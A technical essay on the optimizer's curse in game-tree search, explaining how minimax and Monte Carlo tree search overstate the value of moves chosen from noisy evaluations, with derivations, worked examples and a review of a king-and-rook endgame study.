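# Optimistic bias from choosing the highest noisy evaluation in game-tree search

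## Game trees, learned evaluators and how values are backed up

Programs that play chess, Go and similar games choose moves by searching several moves ahead, estimating how good the resulting positions are, and carrying those estimates back to the current position. The estimates contain errors. Because the search selects high estimates, it tends to choose positions where the error is favourable, so the score for its chosen line is too high on average.

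The bias appears even with one move of lookahead. Suppose a player has three legal moves and all three lead to drawn positions, worth exactly 0 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The program scores them −0.20, +0.05 and +0.15. The errors average zero, but the program plays the move with the highest score and reports a value of +0.15. If each error is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest of the three scores will usually be too high, because it falls below zero only when all three do, which happens one time in eight. Coulom observed in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that when a Go program has many moves and few trial games to judge them by, the move with the highest value is probably just the luckiest one. This effect is known generally as the optimizer's curse, in which the chosen option's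 estimate exceeds its true value on average, even when every estimate is unbiased.

### The tree and the evaluator

A game tree represents the possible continuations of a game. Its root is the current position, and each branch is a legal move that leads to a new position with branches of its own. A ply is one move by one player. The trees for chess and Go are far too large for a program to follow every branch to the end of the game, so it stops early and estimates the values of the positions where it stops, which are called leaves.

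The evaluator is the function that scores a leaf without searching further. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes two evaluators. At the time, the chess program Stockfish used a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. That sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so Stockfish first resolved pending captures and checks with a small extra search. AlphaZero, which the paper introduced, used a deep neural network instead. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move and a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result.

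AlphaZero's network learned to score positions from games the program played against itself, so its score forecasts the result between two players of AlphaZero's strength. Under perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. A score of +0.3 can therefore be a good forecast of self-play and still differ from the value under perfect play. Measuring an evaluator's error requires first choosing which of these values to compare it with.

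Once the yardstick is fixed, any score splits into truth plus error:

$$v(s)=\mu(s)+\varepsilon(s),$$

where $v(s)$ is the evaluator's score for position $s$, $\mu(s)$ its true value and $\varepsilon(s)$ the error. Researchers who build artificial games often draw $\varepsilon$ from a bell curve. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, looked at how well that fits a real evaluator. They took two samples of roughly 100,000 chess positions, all ten plies into the game, used a 20-ply Stockfish search to decide which side was winning, and compared Stockfish's scores without any lookahead. The scores of winning and losing positions overlapped, especially in positions that arose from strong play, and they did not follow a bell curve. So the split into truth and error is harmless bookkeeping, while the bell curve is an assumption that can fail.

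### Minimax

A backup is the rule that turns the values of a position's successors into a value for the position itself. The classic rule assumes that each player picks whatever is best for that player. Write $s_a$ for the position after move $a$, and take all scores from the program's side:

$$V(s)=\begin{cases} v(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is a leaf}\\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if the program is to move}\\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if the opponent is to move.}\end{cases}$$

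Say the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluator gives the leaves after A +0.3 and −0.1, and the leaves after B +0.2 and +0.1. The opponent would hold A to −0.1 and B to +0.1, so the program prefers B and the root gets +0.1. Giving a position the value of its best successor for the player to move is a max backup, and minimax is a max backup at every level. (Programmers usually score each position from the side of the player to move and flip the sign at every ply, so that both players maximise. This version goes by the name negamax.)

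The +0.1 at the root is the raw score of one leaf, copied up two plies. The other three leaves only affected which score the search copied, so the root value includes the evaluator's full error in that score.

Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of the work of minimax. Once the search has found that move B guarantees +0.1, it can discard move A as soon as it finds one reply that holds A to −0.1, without scoring the remaining replies. In a four-ply search with 36 moves in every position, pruning cuts the leaves from about 1.7 million to about 2,600 if the search examines the best moves first, and the root score doesn't change.

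### One pass of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree unevenly, one position at a time, and keeps running statistics for every position in it. It repeats the same pass from the root many times, and AlphaZero made 800 passes per move in its training games.

Selection comes first. The pass starts at the root and picks a move at each position until it steps outside the stored tree. Each pick has to balance looking harder at moves that seem good against checking moves whose poor scores rest on little evidence. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied the bare form of this problem, a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Their rule, UCB1, plays the machine with the highest sum of two terms: its average reward so far, and a margin that is wide for machines the gambler has seldom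 tried. The margin comes from a confidence interval, and the machine's true average almost certainly lies below the sum. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, carried the rule into trees by treating every position as its own row of slot machines, one per move. At position $s$ the search picks the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average of all evaluations from passes that played $a$ at $s$, from the perspective of the player to move at $s$. The visit count $N(s)$ is the number of passes that have gone through $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those that then played $a$. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores; $c=\sqrt{2}$ gives the margin used by Auer and colleagues, who assumed rewards between 0 and 1. With that constant and 100 visits to $s$, the margin is 0.96 for a move with 10 visits and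 0.34 for a move with 80. The logarithm grows slowly but without bound, so the search never permanently abandons a move.

AlphaZero and its descendants use a variant called PUCT. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, written for the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, sets it out in this form:

$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the network gave to move $a$ when it first evaluated $s$, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ has the same role as $c$. With $c_{\text{puct}}=1$, 100 visits to $s$ and 10 visits to the move, a prior of 0.5 gives a bonus of 0.45 and a prior of 0.01 gives 0.009, so a move with a low prior gets more visits only if its average is already high. UCB1 gives an untried move an infinite bonus, so the search tries every move once. Because an untried move has no average, AlphaZero starts it at 0, the value of a draw,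 while Leela starts it at the parent's average minus a penalty.

During expansion, the search adds a position to the tree if the pass reaches one that is not already there. Each pass adds at most one position.

The search then evaluates the new position. If the game is over, it uses the actual result. Otherwise, the original method was to run a playout, which finishes the game quickly from that position, often with random moves, and to use the result as the estimate. *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026), a paper on specialised hardware, states that modern implementations have replaced random playouts with one forward pass through a neural network.

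Backup ends the pass. The search carries the new evaluation $R$ to every position on the path, flipping its sign at each ply, and updates the average and the visit count:

$$Q(s)\leftarrow\frac{N(s)\,Q(s)+R}{N(s)+1},\qquad N(s)\leftarrow N(s)+1.$$

In a mean backup, a position's value is the average of all evaluations made at or below it. When time runs out, AlphaZero in match play and Leela both choose the root move with the most visits, while UCT as Kocsis and Szepesvári described it chooses the move with the highest average.

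### A position's value as a weighted average

The update rule hides a relation that makes mean backups much easier to reason about. The first pass to reach $s$ stopped there and scored $s$ itself. Every later pass went on to one of its successors. So the visits to $s$ number one more than the visits to its moves, and the sum of evaluations splits the same way:

$$Q(s)=\frac{v(s)+\sum_a N(s,a)\,Q(s,a)}{1+\sum_a N(s,a)}.$$

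The value of a position is the visit-weighted average of its successors' values, with its own first evaluation counted as one visit. Suppose the evaluator first scored a position at +0.10. Six later passes played move A and averaged +0.20, two played B and averaged −0.10, and one played C and scored −0.30. The sum is 0.10 + 1.20 − 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.80, and dividing by the ten visits gives a value of +0.08. A max backup on the same numbers would give +0.20.

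The weights change during the search because the selection rule sends more passes to moves with higher averages. Kocsis and Szepesvári used this to show that the mean backup converges to the minimax value. Under UCB1, the expected number of visits to an inferior move grows only with the logarithm of the total, so its share of the average shrinks towards zero, and the bias of the root value falls roughly as $\ln n/n$ after $n$ passes. Their proof assumes that the payoffs at the bottom of the tree are right on average, which doesn't hold when a network misjudges a leaf. The selection rule also gives extra weight to a move the network overrates, at least until deeper passes correct the average.

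### Sampling noise and approximation error

Random play from a drawn position, whose true value is 0, might win 60% of games and lose 40%. A single playout returns +1 or −1, so it is a very poor estimate. The average of 100 playouts has a standard error of about 0.1, and 10,000 playouts reduce it to about 0.01. This part of the error is sampling noise, which changes each time the position is evaluated and shrinks as more playouts are averaged. But the average converges to +0.2. The remaining error of 0.2 is approximation error, which arises here because random players do not defend well, and more playouts do not remove it.

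A fixed network has only approximation error. If it scores a position +0.2 once, it will score it +0.2 every time, so repeating the evaluation adds no information. Go is a partial exception because its rules are unchanged when the board is rotated or reflected. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, evaluated each position in a randomly chosen orientation, so a second evaluation could differ from the first, though there are only eight orientations. Silver and colleagues dropped the practice in AlphaZero because chess and shogi lack this symmetry.

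Nguyen and Ramanujan separate the two errors in their artificial games. One of their evaluators returns the result of a single playout, and another returns the exact average that endless playouts would approach. The second has no sampling noise, so any problems in a search that uses it must have another cause.

A deterministic evaluator is still subject to the optimizer's curse if its errors differ from one option to the next. In the opening example, the scores −0.20, +0.05 and +0.15 could be playout averages or the fixed outputs of a network, and the program would report +0.15 either way. More samples would help only with the playout averages. If the network instead had a shared error, overrating all three positions by the same 0.15, the reported value would again be 0.15 too high, but choosing the highest score would not have added to the error.

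### An inflated score and a wrong move

In the opening example, the score was wrong but the move was fine. A program can also score its chosen move accurately when a better move was available. Let the moves have true values $\mu_i$ and scores $x_i$, and let the program pick the move $k$ with the highest score. The error in the reported score is $x_k-\mu_k$. The loss from choosing move $k$ is $\max_i\mu_i-\mu_k$, which is never negative.

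| True values | Scores | Move picked | Error in the score | Cost of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.20, +0.05, +0.15 | third | +0.15 | 0 |
| +0.30, 0 | +0.10, +0.15 | second | +0.15 | 0.30 |
| +0.50, +0.30 | +0.10, +0.20 | second | −0.10 | 0.20 |

The first two rows have the same inflation but very different consequences, and in the last row the program blunders while reporting a score that is too low. Selection bias is the part of the fourth column's average that arises because the program chose the move for its score, and it does not determine the values in the fifth column.

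The early papers on Monte Carlo tree search measured different quantities, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Coulom recorded how much backed-up values differed from the values that longer searches gave. Kocsis and Szepesvári plotted how often the search picked the wrong move, and they proved separate results for the bias of the value and for the probability of a wrong choice.

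Some decisions, such as when to resign, depend on the size of a score and not on the ranking of moves. In Silver and colleagues' matches, Stockfish resigned after it had evaluated its position as nine pawns down for ten consecutive moves, and AlphaZero resigned when its estimated winning chances fell to 5%. An inflated score delays resignation even if every move is correct.

Inside the tree, choosing a move and estimating its value are harder to separate, because the score of one position affects the choice above it. Coulom argued that a search should aim for the right decision at the root and accurate values everywhere below it. Inflation that adds 0.1 to every root move does not change the choice. If it adds 0.20 to one move and 0.05 to another, the first move will score higher even if it is truly worse by 0.1.

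## How far the highest of several noisy estimates overstates its value

Smith and Winkler gave the optimizer's curse its name in a 2006 paper on business decisions, in which an executive funds the project with the highest estimated value and then tends to earn less than the estimate. Their result applies unchanged to a program choosing among $n$ moves. As before, move $i$ has true value $\mu_i$ and score $x_i$, and the program picks the move $k$ with the highest score. Suppose the scores are unbiased, meaning that each one is right on average whatever the true values are:

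$$E[x_i\mid\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n]=\mu_i.$$

This average is taken over repeated playouts from the same position if the program uses playouts, but a fixed network requires averaging over the many different positions in which the program faces a similar choice.

### Why unbiased scores give a biased maximum

Let $m$ be the move that is truly best. Then

$$x_k-\mu_k\;\ge\;x_k-\mu_m\;\ge\;x_m-\mu_m.$$

The first inequality holds because no move is truly better than $m$, and the second because no move scores higher than $k$. The score of $m$ is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero and the left-hand side averages zero or more. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, the left-hand side averages exactly zero only if the program always picks the best move.

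Adding back what the two inequalities discard gives an exact equation:

$$E[x_k-\mu_k]=E[x_k-x_m]+E[\mu_m-\mu_k].$$

The left side is the selection bias. The last term is the average loss from picking wrong moves, and neither term on the right can be negative. So if the scores are unbiased, the average loss is never larger than the selection bias. It can be far smaller, as with the three drawn moves in the opening example.

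Averaging over many choices does not remove the bias either. Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) considers a decision maker who first learns which of several situations applies and then takes the option that looks better. This is a sensible way to choose in each situation, but averaging the winning estimates to value the whole problem gives a figure that is too high, because each estimate is too high in expectation.

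### Equal options and the expected maximum

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints the example and derives the general formula. If $F(v)$ is the probability that one error falls below $v$, then $F(v)^n$ is the probability that all $n$ do, and the average of the largest error is

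$$E[\max_i\varepsilon_i]=\int v\,n\,F(v)^{n-1}f(v)\,dv,$$

where $f$ is the density of a single error. For two normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ the integral is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. Larger numbers of options generally need numerical integration, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for up to 200.

| Options | Average overstatement, in units of σ | Upper bound √(2 ln n) |
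|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

If 30 moves all lead to a draw, worth 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the highest estimate will average about +0.20. This overstatement is proportional to the noise but grows slowly with the number of moves. A programmer could halve it by running four times as many playouts, which halves the noise, or by cutting the choice from 30 moves to four.

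The bound in the last column has a short derivation. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$e^{\lambda E[\max_i\varepsilon_i]}\le E\big[e^{\lambda\max_i\varepsilon_i}\big]\le\sum_{i=1}^n E\big[e^{\lambda\varepsilon_i}\big]=n\,e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, the second replaces the largest of $n$ positive terms with their sum, and the third is a standard formula for normal errors. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $E[\max_i\varepsilon_i]\le(\ln n)/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln n}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The errors need not be independent, as Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values*. The bound is loose for independent errors, at twice the true figure for two options and still a fifth too high for 100. Q-learning, which takes a maximum over learned values at every update, has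 its own bound.

Both columns assume normally distributed errors. Rare, large errors can produce a much greater overstatement when there are many options, even if the standard deviation is the same. Suppose an evaluator is exactly right 99% of the time and otherwise wrong by a full point, as often upwards as downwards. Its errors also have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 30 drawn moves, the chance that at least one scores +1 is 14%, so the average overstatement is 0.14, less than the 0.20 for normal errors. With 100 moves it is 0.39, compared with 0.25 for normal errors, and exceeds the bound of 0.30. For independent errors that all follow the same distribution, whatever its shape, the average overstatement is at most $\sigma(n-1)/\sqrt{2n-1}$, or about $7\sigma$ for 100 options.

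### Gaps between the true values

The highest score overstates the chosen move's value most when all the moves have the same true value, because its error then equals the largest error among the moves, which it can never exceed. If one move is clearly better than the rest, the program will usually pick it whether its error is positive or negative, so the errors mostly cancel over many choices.

Smith and Winkler measured this with three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$, again with a noise of 1. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the incorrect overstatements they first published to a simulation error and gives new values, some of which appear below. The last column adds the average loss from the choice, calculated from the same normal errors.

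| Gap Δ | Average overstatement (corrected) | Probability of picking the best option | Average cost of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The overstatement falls steadily as the gap widens, while the average loss from wrong choices rises and then falls. A wrong choice does no harm at $\Delta=0$ and is rare at $\Delta=3$, so the loss is largest in between, where the gap is about as large as the noise. A programmer who looked only for the most inflated scores would therefore find the positions where the choice matters least.

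The original numbers in the 2006 paper were much lower, with 0.22 instead of 0.54 at $\Delta=1$, and anyone who relies on them will think that gaps remove the bias quickly. The 2006 numbers agree to within about 0.01 with a different quantity, the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a paper on choosing the best treatment in an experiment, separates the two quantities. It compares the winning estimate with the true value of the chosen treatment and with that of the best one, and shows that the two errors differ by exactly the regret, which is the true value lost by not choosing the best treatment. At $\Delta=1$ the difference is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32, as in the table. Measuring selection bias in a game engine by comparing the root score with the value of the best move would be the same mistake,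 and it would make the bias look too small whenever the program sometimes picks the wrong move.

### Errors that related positions share

The moves available in one position lead to positions that differ by only a move. If the evaluator misjudges a pawn structure, it probably misjudges it in all of them. A simple model splits each error into a shared part and an individual part:

$$\varepsilon_i=\sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i\big).$$

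Here $Z$ and the $e_i$ are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two errors. The shared part is the same for every move, so it has no influence on which one scores highest, and it averages zero. Only the individual parts contribute:

$$E[\max_i\varepsilon_i]=\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;E[\max_i e_i].$$

For equal options, a correlation of $\rho$ therefore multiplies every entry in the first table by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 71% of the overstatement, and 0.9 leaves 32%. At 0.9, the figure for 30 drawn moves falls from 0.20 to 0.06.

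The reduction is larger when the true values differ, because correlation shrinks the noise that affects the choice but not the gaps between the values. For the three separated options with $\Delta=\sigma$, independent errors give an overstatement of $0.54\sigma$. With a correlation of 0.75, the noise that affects the choice is $0.5\sigma$, so the gap is twice the noise and the table gives an overstatement of $0.21\times0.5\sigma$, or about $0.1\sigma$. The probability of choosing the best option rises from 73% to 92%.

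Errors with other distributions follow the same pattern, but the size of the overstatement differs. In an example from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reprints, two equal options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the highest estimate overstates the value by half the fixed amount on average. This average falls to zero if the errors are perfectly positively correlated and rises to the full fixed amount if they are perfectly negatively correlated, because one of the two estimates is then always too high.

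The shared error stays in the score whichever move is chosen. With a correlation of 0.9, it can shift all 30 estimates by roughly $0.95\sigma$ in the same direction.

### Unequal noise

So far every score has been equally reliable, but in Monte Carlo tree search the visit counts of sibling moves can differ by a factor of a hundred, which makes the noise in their playout averages differ by a factor of ten. Consider two drawn moves, one with a noise of 0.20 and the other with 0.05. By symmetry, the program picks each move half the time. Its score is too high by 0.155 on average when it picks the noisier move, and by 0.01 when it picks the other.

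With more moves, the noisy one is also chosen more often than it should be. If nine drawn moves have exact scores of 0 and a tenth has a noisy score, the tenth ranks highest whenever its error is positive, which is half of the time. A random choice among the ten equal moves would pick it one time in ten.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which picking the highest estimate leads to a worse result. Ten boxes of gold coins each have a label that estimates their contents. One box is labeled 50, which is exact. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, which has a standard deviation of about 8. The commenter generated the nine labels at random and got values from 36 to 60. The label of 60 overstates that box's contents by 15 coins, and picking it yields five fewer coins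 than picking the box labeled 50. Four of the other noisy labels were also above 50, so the exact box ranked sixth.

### Shrinking each score towards a prior mean

The box marked 60 looks less attractive to someone who knows roughly how many coins such boxes contain and how unreliable the labels are. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use that knowledge before choosing. Suppose that the true values of the moves are spread around a mean $m_0$ with standard deviation $\tau$ (the prior), and that score $x_i$ has noise $\sigma_i$, both with normal distributions. After seeing the score, the probability of a true value $\mu$ is proportional to

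$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-m_0)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(x_i-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

This is again a normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $(\mu-m_0)/\tau^2=(x_i-\mu)/\sigma_i^2$, and solving for $\mu$ gives the posterior mean:

$$\hat\mu_i=m_0+b_i\,(x_i-m_0),\qquad b_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

The factor $b_i$ is close to 1 for a precise score, which keeps nearly all of its distance from the mean, and close to 0 for a very noisy one. *SAGE* (2026) applies the same formula to a system that tests several prompts in each cycle and promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The correction is large in this system because the noise exceeds the spread of true gains.

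In an example with two moves, each playout returns +1 or −1, so the average of $N$ playouts has a noise of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The prior for each move's value has mean 0 and a spread of 0.1.

| | Move | Playouts | Average | Noise | Factor b | Shrunk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal noise | A | 25 | +0.28 | 0.20 | 0.2 | +0.06 |
| | B | 400 | +0.20 | 0.05 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
| Equal noise | A | 100 | +0.28 | 0.10 | 0.5 | +0.14 |
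| | B | 100 | +0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | +0.10 |

In the first case the program switches from A to B. In the second it still plays A but reports +0.14 instead of +0.28. When the moves share a prior and a noise level, the formula pulls every score towards the same point by the same factor, so their order cannot change. Berman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated experiments with two equally sized groups. Picking the highest raw average was the best way to avoid regret wherever the treatments differed, although corrected estimates often gave a more accurate value for the winner.

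Replacing the raw scores with posterior means removes the bias. A raw score is unbiased for given true values, but the program knows only the scores when it chooses. The posterior mean is the average true value given those scores, $\hat\mu_i=E[\mu_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_n]$, and the scores fully determine which move $k$ has the highest posterior mean. So $E[\mu_k-\hat\mu_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_n]=0$, whichever move that is. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that this choice is at least as good on average as that of any other rule using the same scores, since no such rule can pick a move with a higher posterior mean.

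### A usable prior and a known noise level

That argument holds only if the prior matches the true values the program encounters. A prior that is too wide shrinks the scores too little. If three options have equal true values and the program assumes a spread as large as the noise, it halves the scores and keeps half of the overstatement, $0.42\sigma$. A completely flat prior doesn't shrink the scores at all, so the full overstatement remains.

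For a game program, the relevant prior is the distribution of true values among the moves available in one position, which can be much narrower than the distribution over all positions. Suppose the true values of all positions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the evaluator's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true values of the 30 moves in a level position have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Over all positions, the correct shrinkage factor is 0.96, so the scores need almost no correction, and positions scored +0.2 are worth about +0.2 on average. Among the 30 moves, the correct factor is 0.2. The highest-scoring move scores about +0.23 on average but is worth only about +0.05. An evaluator can therefore be well calibrated on a large test set and still greatly overstate the value of the highest-scoring move in a position.

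The program can estimate the spread among siblings from their scores, whose variance is the sum of $\tau^2$ and the noise variance. Subtracting the known noise variance leaves $\tau^2$. In the example, the variance of the scores should be 0.0125, of which 0.01 is noise. But a sample variance from 30 moves has a standard error of about 26%, or 0.0033, which is larger than the remaining 0.0025. The estimate of $\tau^2$ could easily come out as zero, and then the program would treat all the moves as equal. Berman and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation when there are few options. A second limitation they name, which matters in chess, is that shrinkage understates an option that really is far better than the rest. If one of the 30 moves wins by force and scores +0.9, a factor of 0.2 reduces its score to +0.18. The program would still play it, but the score would no longer show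 that the game is won.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, also warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. They give each experiment its own shrinkage factor to limit the damage from a poor prior. A similar method would suit games, because most moves in a position may be about equal while one wins or loses outright, which a single bell curve describes poorly.

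The noise level is easy to obtain for playouts because the number of playouts determines it. For a fixed network, someone has to compare its scores with more accurate ones, such as those from a much deeper search. The comparison also has to separate the individual errors from the shared one, since only the individual part, $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, belongs in the formula for siblings. Using the full $\sigma$ would shrink the differences between siblings too much, and shrinking towards their average does not reduce the shared error. A program with two independent scores for each move can avoid the prior by choosing a move with one set and reporting its value from the other, but a fixed network gives only one score per move.

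## What the overestimate does when two players alternate

In a game tree the opponent also chooses, and favors leaves that the evaluator underrates from the program's side. This pushes the program's score down, while the program's own choices push it up, but the two effects do not cancel.

### Three moves and three replies

Suppose the program has three moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and all nine resulting positions are drawn and worth 0. The evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. As before, the results scale with that standard deviation.

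Minimax assumes that the opponent answers each move with the lowest of three scores. The highest of three such errors averages +0.85, so by symmetry the lowest averages −0.85, and all the program's moves look bad. The program then takes the highest of the three minima. Its average is easier to find with the signs reversed, as the lowest of three maxima. If $\Phi$ is the probability that a single error falls below some value, then the highest of three falls below it with probability $\Phi^3$, and the lowest of three such maxima with probability

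$$1-(1-\Phi^3)^3=3\Phi^3-3\Phi^6+\Phi^9.$$

Each power $\Phi^n$ is the distribution of the highest of $n$ errors, so the average follows from the expected maxima for 3, 6 and 9 options:

$$3(0.846)-3(1.267)+1.485=0.222.$$

Reversing the signs again gives an average root score of −0.22, which still favours the opponent. The program's choice gains 0.62, which offsets about three quarters of the 0.85 that the opponent gained. The program gains less because the lowest of three errors varies less than a single error does, with a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 1.

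### Odd and even depths

If the search stops one ply earlier, the program makes the only choice and the average score is +0.85. If it instead goes one ply deeper, the program again makes the last choice above the leaves. The table gives the average root score for a tree where every position is drawn and has three moves, with the program to move at the root.

| Search depth in plies | Last choice above the leaves | Average root score, in units of σ |
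|---|---|---|
| 1 | program | +0.85 |
| 2 | opponent | −0.22 |
| 3 | program | +0.66 |
| 4 | opponent | −0.34 |
| very deep, odd | program | +0.47 |
| very deep, even | opponent | −0.47 |

If a program deepens its search one ply at a time, its score for a drawn position would jump by about one standard deviation of the noise at every step. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the score would go from −0.02 to +0.07 and back to −0.03. Comparing depths that are both odd or both even is a better way to tell whether a score is really rising with depth. Real engines can show similar swings for another reason, because an evaluator that ignores whose turn it is tends to overrate the side that has just moved.

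The bias does not fade with depth but approaches a limit. Let $u$ be the probability that a leaf scores below a given threshold. Taking the max over three leaves and then the min over three such maxima changes $u$ to $1-(1-u^3)^3$. Repeating this leaves $u = 0.682$ unchanged but moves lower values towards 0 and higher values towards 1. After many plies, the root score is therefore almost certain to lie close to the 68th percentile of the leaf scores, which for normal errors is +0.47 standard deviations. If the opponent makes the last move before the leaves, the limit is −0.47.

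These figures assume independent errors. If every leaf shares part of its error with every other leaf, they all shrink by the same factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ as in the one-move case and keep their signs. But sometimes only the replies to the same move share errors, for example because that move fixed a pawn structure that the evaluator misjudges. An error common to all three replies doesn't affect which reply the opponent chooses, but it does affect which move the program chooses. With a correlation of 0.5 between replies to the same move and none between replies to different moves, the opponent's choice lowers each move's score by only 0.60. The program's choice then adds about 0.75, so the root score averages about +0.15 even though the opponent chose last. The sign changes at a correlation of roughly 0.3. The bias therefore reliably favours whoever chooses last above the leaves when errors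 are scattered, but it can favour the other player when the evaluator misjudges whole branches.

### King and rook against king

In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko measured the bias in a real chess endgame with a complete table of true values. White has a king and a rook, Black has only a king, and White tries to give mate in as few moves as possible. The table covers 28,056 positions with Black to move, leaving out symmetrical duplicates from the more than 200,000 legal positions. White can force mate in one to 16 moves in 25,233 of them. The rest are draws or positions where Black is already mated.

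To imitate an imperfect evaluator, they added a normally distributed error to the value of every position, with a standard deviation between 0.25 and 20 moves, depending on the evaluator. They allowed negative distances to mate so that the errors stayed symmetrical even for positions close to mate. Each position kept its corrupted value throughout a search, so this was approximation error and not sampling noise. They then ran minimax to every even depth up to 32 plies, which is deep enough to reach mate from the hardest position. These searches took little computation because the whole endgame fits in one array, and they could use the results of one search as leaf values for the next, which went two plies deeper. The search could recognise a stalemate or a lost rook, but not a mate.

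Sadikov and colleagues measure values in moves to mate, so a low number is good for White, and White minimises. They define the bias as the average of the true value minus the backed-up value, $\mu_i-x_i$. If a position needs 8 moves but is scored as 6, the difference is +2, so a positive bias means that the scores are too optimistic for White. Every leaf has Black to move, so White always makes the last choice above the leaves.

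All the evaluators started with a bias close to zero. Search gave them a large positive bias, which was larger for noisier evaluators. Most of it appeared between depth 0, where the program reads the value from the table, and depth 2, where it first minimaxes. The sign of the bias and the depth at which it appeared both agree with the calculation above.

Sadikov and colleagues explain that White's choice at the bottom selects values that are too low, and that Black's choice one ply higher can't correct this because nearly all the values it selects from are already biased. This is too strong as a general claim, since the program's choice recovered three quarters of the loss in the tree with three moves and three replies. It fits their endgame better because White's rook and king can have up to 22 moves, while Black's king has at most eight. If White had 20 equally good moves and Black had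 four, White's choice would shift the score by 1.87 standard deviations and Black's would reverse only 0.54 of that. The true values of the moves differ, so the real shift must be smaller, but the imbalance remains.

Judged by raw accuracy, deeper search looked useless. For evaluators with an initial error below about three moves, the typical error of the backed-up values fell slightly, stayed level or grew. For the noisier ones it only grew. But the squared error has two parts:

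$$\frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-x_i)^2=\text{bias}^2+\sigma'^2,$$

where $\sigma'$ is the spread that remains after subtracting the bias from every error. This remaining spread fell sharply with search for the better evaluators and then levelled off. For the noisier group it fell at first and later rose again.

Choosing between just two equal moves already has this effect. If their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error across the two is 1. The squares of the higher and lower errors add up to the same total as the squares of the original two, and by symmetry each is half of that total on average. The higher score therefore has a root-mean-square error of 1, the same as a single leaf. That error now combines a bias of 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.83 around it, so search has made the scores more consistent but no closer to the truth.

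The program's play improved along with the bias-corrected values. Sadikov and colleagues played out all 25,233 winning positions, with White using the corrupted evaluator and Black defending perfectly, and counted how many extra moves White took. With an error of 0.25 moves, White played almost perfectly without any search. With the other usable evaluators, White played better as search depth increased, until its play reached a plateau. With errors of 5 and 20 moves, White could not force mate within 50 moves. So over much of the range, the program's moves improved even though its scores stayed as inaccurate as before or became less accurate.

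These results come from one simple endgame in which the errors were independent from position to position. Independent errors produce a large selection bias, but they leave no region of the board where the evaluator is consistently wrong. A real evaluator would probably show a smaller shift and more errors that search can't average out.

### Shifts that differ between moves

Sadikov and colleagues argue that the shift in the endgame they studied was roughly the same for every move and so did not change their ranking. But the shift depends on the number of options, which can differ between moves.

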